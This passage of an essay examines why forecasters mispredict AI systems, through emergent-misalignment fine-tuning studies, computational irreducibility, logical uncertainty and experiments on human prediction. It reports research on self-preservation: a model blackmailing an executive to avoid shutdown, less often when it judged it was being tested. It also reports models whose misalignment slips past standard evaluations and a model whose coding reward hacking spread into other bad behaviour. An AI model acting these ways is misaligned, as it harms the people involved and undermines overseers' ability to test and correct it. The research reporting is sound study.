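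Some predictions made after the first result was known were good. *On emergent misalignment* reports that Claude 3.7, when asked about possible follow-up experiments, gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, and Betley and colleagues later found that it did. A commenter known as Janus expected the effect to be stronger in more capable models, and results from GPT-4.1 seem to confirm this. These are only two successes, and the first version of Betley and colleagues' paper already contained some evidence about weaker models. But they are consistent with forecaster shift having caused part of the original surprise, since seeing one example of the new behavior would then make related cases easier to predict.

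### Tests that miss the misalignment

The original experiments had already suggested that the wording of a question matters. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when it was asked to answer in the form of Python code. Models fine-tuned on sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, gave the most misaligned answers when the questions imitated the format of that data.

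In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this shift can make a misaligned model look safe. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy earlier research had proposed. Then they asked the same eight questions with and without an instruction to fill in a code template and answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the training mix | Instruction to answer in Python | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
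|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior could also pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

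In these cases the system shift is in the test, because the standard questions are less like the fine-tuning data than the prompts that cause trouble are. A developer who runs only the standard questions and then predicts how the model will treat programmers faces a forecaster shift, and repeating those questions won't help.

The same problem affected one of the original comparisons. Models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching had seemed fine, but Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after this training when the prompts mentioned an educational purpose. So the user's reason for requesting the code limits misalignment but doesn't reliably prevent it.

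Models sometimes behave differently when they appear to recognize a test. In an experiment from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

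This doesn't prove that recognizing a test caused the better behavior. The researchers did not assign the model's conclusion at random, and whatever led it to write that the situation was real might also have made blackmail more likely. If the link is causal, though, it is a difficult kind of forecaster shift, because testing changes the behavior the tester wants to predict. The fish recipe example doesn't depend on the model recognizing a test, since a model can pass an ordinary test simply because none of the questions mention fish.

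### How often the effect appears

Whether the researchers in the survey were wrong to expect narrow effects also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced broad misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each one twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two models showed significantly more misalignment after insecure code than after secure code both times. Three showed it once, and seven never did. A prediction that insecure code would not make a model broadly misaligned would have been wrong for GPT-4o but right for most of these models.

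The two consistent cases were among the largest models, but other kinds of data have a stronger effect on small models. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which bad medical, financial or sports advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. So the results for insecure code can't be used to predict what other bad examples would do.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from experiments on a Qwen model that stopping early would not be a simple fix. The two teams used different models and measures, which may explain the disagreement.

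Other details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior at first seemed to correct misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. After the researchers removed those differences, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

A forecast of misalignment also has to specify which behaviors count. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors they showed, so someone who predicted the overall rate correctly could still be wrong about what a model will do.

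The problem also appears to occur outside artificial experiments. In the interview, Evans describes research in which Anthropic used methods close to its normal ones to train a Claude model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviors unrelated to coding. Evans also says that Anthropic had trained internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, and had been using them without realizing that they had become somewhat malicious.

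### Does distribution shift explain the errors?

Almost every forecast is about conditions that differ somewhat from those observed, so people can nearly always point to a distribution shift after a surprise, but the shift alone doesn't explain the error. The maze readers and the survey respondents both had to predict behavior in conditions they had not seen, yet many of the readers got the general pattern right and most of the respondents apparently didn't.

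Knowing that a shift exists doesn't tell a forecaster what will change. One commenter quoted in *On emergent misalignment* would have expected the insecure-code model to become less capable in general and to start offering to hack things when asked about software. That forecast allowed for a shift but was wrong about the result. A useful explanation has to specify which differences matter and how they affect behavior.

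Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, come closer to this. They measured how far a prompt is from the fine-tuning data, using the activations of the model before fine-tuning. If **a** is the model's activations for the prompt and **c** is the average of its activations for the training prompts, then:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **c**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**c**‖)

Researchers fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and gave them 822 prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

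So these models behave more normally as the system shift grows. Emergent misalignment surprised people because the bad behavior spread so far, not because unfamiliar prompts made the model behave strangely. People may also have misjudged the distance between the training data and the prompts. Insecure code and marital advice seem to a person to have little in common, but the relevant measure is how similar the model's activations are for the two.

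The correlation of −0.73 probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation, and reported the correlation for the network layer where it was strongest. In the bad-advice datasets, but not for insecure code, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer also tended to be closer to the training data, so some of the correlation may come from that freedom.

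Their experiments with format are stronger evidence that similarity matters, because they changed similarity directly. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code that returns the same advice. Changes like this, which kept the content the same, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested.

Distance can help a forecaster guess which prompts will be affected most, but it doesn't show whether the answers will be malicious or merely confused. Distance also failed to predict how harmfulness would change when Li and colleagues paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens to them. They got better predictions from a measure they fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers to other prompts, but that measure works only after someone has trained the model and seen some of its misbehavior.

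## Computational irreducibility and behavior that has no shortcut

Researchers had to fine-tune a model and read its answers to discover emergent misalignment. The outcome of training may be computationally irreducible, in which case no amount of good judgment could have replaced the experiment.

### Wolfram's definition

The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s. Wolfram (1985) points out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that simulating every step of a system shows what it will do. Physicists look for shorter methods, such as the formula that gives an idealized planet's position on any date without tracing its orbit up to then. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. Wolfram allows for small savings in *A New Kind of Science*, but predicting an irreducible process still takes almost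 as many steps as the process itself.

His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbors is 1. Under rule 30, a cell whose left neighbor is 0 becomes 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbor is 1. If the left neighbor is 1, the cell becomes 1 only if the cell itself and its right neighbor are both 0.

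| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After a power-of-two number of steps, such as 1,024, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away started as 1. Any other number of steps can be split into powers of two, with one jump for each, so skipping ahead 1,000 steps takes six jumps.

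Rule 30, Wolfram's best-known example, has no obvious shortcut of this kind. In 2019, more than 30 years after his paper, Wolfram still had no proof that it lacks one, and he offered a prize for settling whether finding the middle cell at step *n* always takes at least about *n* operations.

Wolfram's argument is stronger for automata that can act as general-purpose computers. If some method could always predict such an automaton in far fewer steps than the automaton itself takes, someone could set up the automaton to run that method, and it would reach its own result sooner than it does, which is a contradiction. This shows only that some starting rows are hard to predict, because a general-purpose computer can also run trivial programs. Wolfram says only that the other complex patterns in the 1985 paper are "probably" irreducible.

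### Undecidability, chaos and randomness

Irreducibility concerns what a process will do after a given number of steps. Wolfram explains that undecidability arises when someone asks about the final outcome after a possibly infinite number of steps.

The standard example is the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

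These theorems don't directly limit predictions about an ordinary language model. If its prompts and answers have a maximum length, it always stops, and the number of possible prompts is finite. With 100,000 kinds of token, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Someone could in principle test all of them to find out whether the model ever gives a certain answer, so the question is decidable, although nobody could finish the test. Undecidability is more relevant to an agent that can run programs and store data without limit. Even then, the theorems rule out only a method that works for every program, so a particular agent might still be easy to analyze.

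In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the outcome. Forecasts fail because no one can measure those conditions exactly. Rounding differences had a similar effect when they led identical prompts to different answers about Feynman. Irreducibility is a problem even for someone who knows the starting conditions perfectly. A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. In Rule 90, changing one cell eventually changes cells far away, yet the shortcut still works.

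Randomness differs from computational irreducibility because a forecaster can't learn what a random process will do by running a copy of it, whereas running rule 30 gives the right answer every time. Computational irreducibility is therefore distinct from irreducible error, despite the similar names. A forecaster with unlimited computing power would have no irreducible error on rule 30, but would still have an expected log loss of 0.69 on a fair coin toss. A language model that samples its tokens can combine both difficulties. Running it many times reveals the probabilities of its outputs, but not which output it will produce next.

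### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Turing's argument also works with a time limit, and this version proves that some problems can be solved in a given number of steps but not in far fewer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first form of this result, called the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. If *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*), then computers can solve some problem in about *g*(*n*) steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but not in about *f*(*n*) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in about *n*².

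A program can take the text of a second program as input, run the second program on that text for a limited time, and give the opposite answer. If the second program finishes within the limit, the two programs give different answers on the second program's text. No program that fast can therefore solve the problem the first program solves.

The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular trained network's behavior has a shortcut. It concerns problems whose inputs can grow without limit, and it guarantees only that every faster method fails on some inputs. A network is a single finite object, and users care about the prompts they send. The amount of arithmetic inside a network doesn't establish whether there is a shortcut either. For example, anyone can predict a large network that has learned to answer "yes" to everything, even though it performs billions of multiplications for each answer.

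### Do AI systems perform irreducible computations?

Someone who blames irreducibility for people's errors about AI has to defend three claims:

1. AI systems perform irreducible computations.
2. People can't carry out those computations in their heads.
3. People who can't carry them out must mispredict the system.

Whether AI systems perform irreducible computations depends on how long they compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. For prompts of the same length, one pass through the layers takes about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard.

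In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They assume that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only slowly (logarithmically) with input length. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple voting units can then reproduce the pass, however long the input is. If a widely held but unproved conjecture about computer memory is also true, there are fairly ordinary problems, such as solving systems of linear equations, that no such transformer can solve in one pass for inputs of every length.

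One pass does many calculations in parallel but few in sequence, so it can't follow an irreducible process for thousands of steps. Reasoning models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token can build on all the earlier ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, if the number of intermediate tokens can grow polynomially with the input. A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens runs 800,000 layers in sequence. With access to a programming tool, it can run rule 30 for a million steps.

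These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable connection strengths. They don't show that trained models usually perform irreducible computations, and some evidence suggests that smaller computations can often predict the next few tokens. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) had a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check those guesses in parallel. This made the large model two to three times faster without changing its outputs, which was possible only because the small model often guessed correctly. But the large model still had to check every token, so the small one could not fully replace it.

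### The hardness assumptions that fell in October 2026

The case for irreducibility often rests on people's failure to find a shortcut. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have long reasoned in the same way. They can rarely prove that a useful problem has no fast solution, so they adopt hardness assumptions and work out what follows. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three of the best-known hardness assumptions.

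| Problem | Assumed minimum number of steps | Number of steps in the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of *n* numbers add up to 0? | About *n*^2 | *n*^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths: how far apart are each two of *n* points in a network? | About *n*^3 | *n*^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT: can *n* yes-or-no variables satisfy a list of conditions, each on three of them? | 2^(*cn*) for some *c* > 0 | 2^(*Cn* log log *n* / √log *n*) for some constant *C* |

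The assumption about 3-SAT is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its refutation also disproves a stronger version that researchers had based many other results on. For any positive *c*, however small, the new exponent is less than *cn* once *n* is large enough.

Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm behind the first two results, which *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened. The algorithm multiplies matrices but skips most of the work for unneeded entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix problem, mostly to argue that it must be hard. It turned out to be easier than expected, so the same conversions gave faster solutions to both problems.

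OpenAI's AI and an internal Claude model both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Computers have checked proofs of all three results. Simpler proofs about 3-SAT followed within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another a month later.

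Experts had believed these assumptions on fairly thin evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written roughly two years earlier. He believed that 3SUM had no much faster solution because many people had looked for one, and he also cited personal opinion. He regretted the lack of anything like the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a fast solution to 3-SAT would give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success.

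*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture, another hardness assumption, which holds that even good approximate solutions to certain puzzles are hard to find. Gasarch jokes that he has now been right about one of his four favorite assumptions. That sample is too small and selective to estimate how often such beliefs are wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat decades of failed searching as proof that no shortcut exists, including for a cellular automaton or a neural network.

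In practice, the new algorithms save very little computation. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, ignoring constant factors. For 3-SAT, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Under a definition of irreducibility that allows small savings, these problems could still count as irreducible at any practical size, at least with these algorithms.

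The time hierarchy theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly) remains open. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, and that results derived from the refuted hypothesis may still be true. Gasarch suggests weaker replacements, such as the assumption that 3SUM takes at least about *n*^1.5 steps, but adds that AI may beat that bound too.

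None of this makes a chatbot easier or harder to predict. The assumptions were never about trained networks, so anyone who cited them to show that AI behavior has no shortcut was already applying them beyond their scope.

### What a person can and can't compute

People can't run these systems in their heads. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of its connections) performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. At one operation per second, a person would need about 500 years to produce a single token.

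People can't calculate by hand what a model will do, but this is poor evidence that its behavior is irreducible. They would be unable to do so even if the computation were highly reducible. A shortcut that removed 99.9% of the work would still leave six months of arithmetic per token, and a forecaster needs a method that takes a few minutes. Most AI behavior could have shortcuts that take far too long for a forecaster to use.

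People can also predict a model's answer without imitating its procedure. To predict what a good model will answer to "What is 17 times 24?", they can do the multiplication. If they have access to the model, they can also run it, which usually costs very little. Running it isn't an option when the model doesn't exist yet, and it doesn't help when an action must be approved before anyone sees the result.

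### Coarse features of an irreducible process

The claim that people must mispredict an irreducible system is the weakest of the three. Wolfram acknowledged in his 1985 paper that simpler computations may answer some questions about such systems.

In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) grouped a cellular automaton's cells into blocks, described each block by a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks follow exactly. They found such rules for some automata of each type in Wolfram's classification, including at least one that can act as a general-purpose computer.

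Rule 146 is a simple illustration. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbors are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbor is 1. From most starting rows, the pattern looks disordered. But we can predict part of its behavior if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and check only whether each block is all 1s at every third step. Under this rule, three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s, so a block is all 1s exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all 1s three steps earlier. Any finite stretch of all-1 blocks therefore shrinks from both ends and disappears, and we can calculate when.

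This prediction is exact but not very informative, because after a while the answer is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that irreducible processes can have predictable features. Those may or may not be the features people care about, depending on the system.

Some AI behavior can be predicted with a shortcut. Simple distances were enough to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in most new mazes and, more roughly, which prompts would get harmful answers after fine-tuning. In both cases, researchers had to collect many results before they knew the shortcut worked.

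An irreducible task can even make a model's success easier to forecast. Suppose someone asks a model for the middle cell of rule 30 after a million steps. If it has to answer at once, it will probably do little better than chance, unless it has memorized the answer. If it can write and run a program, it will probably be right. A forecaster can make both predictions without knowing whether the cell is 0 or 1.

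A forecaster who can't compute an answer also doesn't have to be wrong about it. On a yes-or-no question, they can still say 50%, which would have beaten the players' average in Carlini's game. Deciding how confident to be when the reasoning is unfinished is a problem of logical uncertainty.

### Exact outputs and errors in one direction

Irreducibility is a plausible reason why nobody can predict a model's long outputs exactly. If a method that uses much less compute than the model predicts each token of a 5,000-token answer with 99.9% accuracy, and its mistakes are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of getting the whole text right. To do much better, a forecaster might have to run the model, even when its settings make the text repeatable. But people usually want to predict whether an answer will be correct or whether the model will behave badly, and hardly ever the exact words of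 a long output.

Irreducibility is a poor explanation for errors that lean consistently in one direction. A lack of computing power doesn't explain why people's predictions of GPT-4o lean toward human choices. It could explain why people all miss a single question in the same way, since they all lack the same calculation, but over many unrelated questions the errors should go in both directions. If they don't, forecasters can correct for the lean with simple arithmetic, so there is a shortcut they aren't using.

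Forecasts of ChatGPT's performance in school mathematics, for example, would have been more accurate if people had given the same estimate for every problem. This also takes less thought than adjusting for how hard each problem is for humans.

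## Logical uncertainty about a system whose workings are known

Anyone who knows a formula for π has enough information to work out its billionth decimal digit, but nearly everyone would have to guess it. They are logically uncertain about the digit because they haven't done the calculation. They could find the digit by calculating it, without any new observations, whereas they couldn't work out whether a fair coin will land heads just by thinking about it.

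A person who gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance has a log loss of 2.30, whichever digit is correct. Someone who does the calculation without a mistake has a loss of 0.

A forecaster who has a language model's complete weights (the strengths of its connections), the prompt and the software is still uncertain about the output until they run the model. But if the software samples tokens at random, working through all of the model's arithmetic gives only the probabilities of different outputs. If a model answers "yes" on 70% of attempts, a forecaster who had said 50% would lower their expected loss by only 0.08 by learning the true probability.

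### Why standard probability theory excludes it

Standard probability theory gives certainties a probability of 1 and adds up the probabilities of things that can't both happen. Suppose one statement, A, implies another, B. Then B can be true either together with A or without it, so:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

Let A describe the weights, the prompt and the repeatable software, and let B be "the model answers yes". If A implies B, a forecaster who is certain of A must give B a probability of 1. Giving it 50% breaks the rules of probability, even if nobody has enough computing power to find out the model's answer. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

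A common defense of the rules is that someone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose. If the billionth digit is 7, a person who gives 7 a 10% chance will accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and is certain to lose 90 cents. But a bookmaker would have to work out the digit first to exploit this deliberately.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012), Hacking objects that the theory of personal probability requires a person to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposes a weaker standard, under which people's probabilities need only respect what they know. Someone can know the formula for π without knowing the digit, so they can reasonably give each possible digit a 10% probability until they do the calculation.

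The statistician I. J. Good had a similar idea, which he first called evolving probability and later dynamic probability, and applied it to chess. Both players can see the whole board, so analyzing a position gives a player no new data, but it can still reasonably change the player's estimate of the chance of winning.

A simpler example is whether 1,001 is prime. Fifteen percent of the numbers from 900 to 1,100 are prime, and a person can improve on that estimate by checking small divisors.

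| What the person has worked out | Chance that 1,001 is prime |
|---|---|
| Only its approximate size | 15% |
| It isn't even | 30% |
| It isn't a multiple of 3 either | 45% |
| It isn't a multiple of 5 either | 56% |
| It equals 7 × 143 | 0% |

Each estimate is sensible given the work done so far. But 1,001 isn't prime, so the person's log loss rises from 0.16 to 0.82 before it falls to 0. Good reasoning improves forecasts on average over many numbers, but it can temporarily make a particular forecast worse, so one question is too few to test whether thinking helps.

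### Logical induction

Good and Hacking allow probabilities to change through thought, but this leaves open what makes one unfinished estimate better than another. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes an answer that treats probabilities as market prices.

Each day, a program adds newly proved theorems to a list, and the reasoner sets a price for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds some fixed amount, across every outcome that the proved theorems haven't yet ruled out. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical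 Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, defines an efficient trader as one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for tickets that pay $1 if a particular remote digit of π is 7. If about one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader who sells a ticket on each will make about 20 cents per ticket on average, indefinitely. The price has to fall toward 10 cents to stop this, unless there is an efficient way to tell which digits are 7s.

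The main theorem is that, for any theorem-proving program, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. The proof combines all the efficient traders into one "trading firm" that caps each trader's losses. An algorithm then sets each day's prices so that the firm can make almost nothing from its trades, whatever turns out to be true. If any trader could exploit these prices, the firm could too, and the algorithm prevents that.

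Such prices eventually settle, and in the limit they obey the ordinary rules of probability. They can also come to reflect patterns among statements before the program proves the individual statements. So a reasoner can be uncertain about the consequences of what it knows and still meet a precise standard of good reasoning.

The theorem doesn't help with practical forecasting, because it only concerns the long run. A trader can make only a limited profit in a million days, so the sequence would still satisfy the criterion if every price for the first million days were 50 cents. A forecaster who wants to know how a model will answer a prompt tomorrow therefore gets no guarantee about tomorrow's price. The algorithm in the proof is also far too slow to use.

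### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

People can sometimes predict the result of a computation much better than its steps. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, names this after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself. If you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all unaided, but can still expect to lose.

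Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Your forecasts of the next move are the same for both opponents, but you should expect much better results when playing against RandomBlue. This is because its surprising moves are probably blunders, while a surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it found something you missed.

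A logically omniscient forecaster who made identical forecasts for every move by two players would also give them identical chances of winning, because multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of each complete game. People can make identical forecasts for the moves and still expect different chances of winning only because they can't do this calculation for the enormous number of possible games.

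The larger the difference in strength between two players, the more confident one can be about who will win. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) explains that in the Elo rating system, a 100-point rating advantage predicts that the stronger player will take 64% of the points in play. The table extends this to larger gaps with the standard Elo formula, and its last column assumes no draws.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected share of points | Lowest expected log loss when forecasting the winner |
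|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.65 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.06 |

At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves, and a forecaster who gives each of them a 5% chance has a log loss of 3.00. The same forecaster could be almost certain who will win if the players' ratings differ by 800 points. If they differ by 100, a forecaster who knows which player is stronger can predict the winner only slightly better than by tossing a coin.

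A forecaster can infer the result from a player's strength only if the forecaster knows the player's goal and the player is reliably competent at achieving it.

If a forecaster is wrong about a system's goal, the system's competence can make the prediction worse. A grandmaster who wants a child to win will lose about as reliably as they would normally win. The mouse in the maze experiment was good at finding its way, but anyone who assumed its goal was the cheese would often have been wrong about where it would go.

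The other premise did not hold in 1996, when Deep Blue lost its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, even though its programmers had built it to win. According to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), Kasparov won that match 4–2, and Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. Even a forecaster who understood Deep Blue's goal perfectly would have been premature in confidently predicting a win in 1996.

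Competence also has to be reliable from step to step. A player who finds excellent moves 99% of the time and makes a losing blunder the other 1% will blunder in about a third of 40-move games. Language models can have the same problem on long tasks. It is harder to detect in them than in a chess program, whose rating is based on many games of the same kind. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, could solve hard school mathematics problems, but this didn't make it any more reliable on easy ones.

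### People who could see the rules

To find out whether logical uncertainty causes people's errors, researchers have to give people all the facts they need. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) came close to this by asking people to run small models by hand. Each participant worked with a decision tree (a flow chart of simple comparisons), a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. They calculated each model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then worked out its answer after a small change to the input. The table covers the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

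| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

The instructions broke the calculations for the regression and the network into multiplications and additions, with boxes for the intermediate results. Participants were still wrong about the network 40% of the time. After the change, they could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them, and their accuracy on the network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A participant who knew they were right 60% of the time could have given their answer a 60% chance of being correct, for an expected log loss of 0.67. Giving it a 95% chance would have raised the expected loss to about 1.2.

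The inputs and the model's rules fully determined the answers, so missing facts about the model can't explain these errors. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the regression and network tasks, which would be a different problem from unfinished reasoning. They also suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, and a language model needs billions for each token.

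People may predict a model's output less accurately when they can see its rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), about 1,000 people guessed what price a model would predict for New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Participants were in four groups, which differed in whether they saw the weights and whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight. All of them first saw the model's predictions for ten practice apartments.

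The group that saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors, as the researchers had predicted. The group that saw all eight weights made the largest, even though they could have calculated the model's prediction exactly. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison that put the eight-weight group last, but the result is more credible because it appeared in both experiments. They suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people.

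These results show that people can have the relevant facts and still predict badly, but not how much better the participants could have done by thinking longer. The participants received a flat payment, so they had little reason to do eight multiplications for each apartment.

Some errors in the same study look more like anthropomorphism. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, participants who couldn't see the model's weights guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants assumed the model would notice how odd the apartment was, as a person might. But the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless.

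### Does more thinking time help?

If logical uncertainty is the cause, people's errors should shrink when they have more time to think, even without new data. The experiments with visible rules didn't vary how much time people had. Slack and colleagues found that people took longer over models with more operations, sometimes more than 30 minutes, but this only shows that harder calculations take longer. They also cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex rules made people slower but not significantly less accurate. People may have stayed accurate by taking more time, or the rules may have been simple enough that the extra complexity caused few mistakes.

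Studies of programmers have a similar limitation. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which 50 computer science students read a short function and predicted its exact output. Some versions of each function were harder to read than others. This design is useful because it changes the reasoning a person has to do without changing what the code does. But the experiment recorded how long students took rather than assigning them different amounts of time.

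*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) combines data from several such experiments, including one in which 73 people read C code and made 6,069 predictions of its output. That experiment was about "atoms of confusion", small pieces of code that readers easily misunderstand. In C, for instance, `a = b++` sets `a` to the value of `b` before `b` increases by 1. A reader who doesn't know this rule lacks a fact that more thinking probably won't supply, while one who knows the rule but overlooks it is logically uncertain or careless, and might correct the mistake with more time.

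*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest test of thinking time, though it did not involve AI behavior. In the study, 619 volunteers judged numerical statements without looking anything up. One statement was that the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has more than 12 million people and can picture the clock has enough information to reject the statement. Volunteers gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute, then again during another three.

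The volunteers' final forecasts were significantly more accurate than their first ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. Many first answers were 50%, and people became more confident as they thought, as one would expect if some of their uncertainty was logical. However, 15 seconds may have been barely enough to read some of the questions, and volunteers could stop before their time ran out. Evans and colleagues warn that their data have serious limitations and suggest that a task requiring more thought might show a larger difference.

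There is very little direct evidence about how people predict AI systems. In the experiment with GPT-4o's choices, people who spent longer than usual on a problem projected their own tastes slightly less, but they chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. A proper experiment would randomly give people one minute or twenty to predict a small model's behavior from its visible rules, pay them for accuracy, and use many questions. Another group could get extra samples of the model's behavior instead of extra time, to show which helps more.

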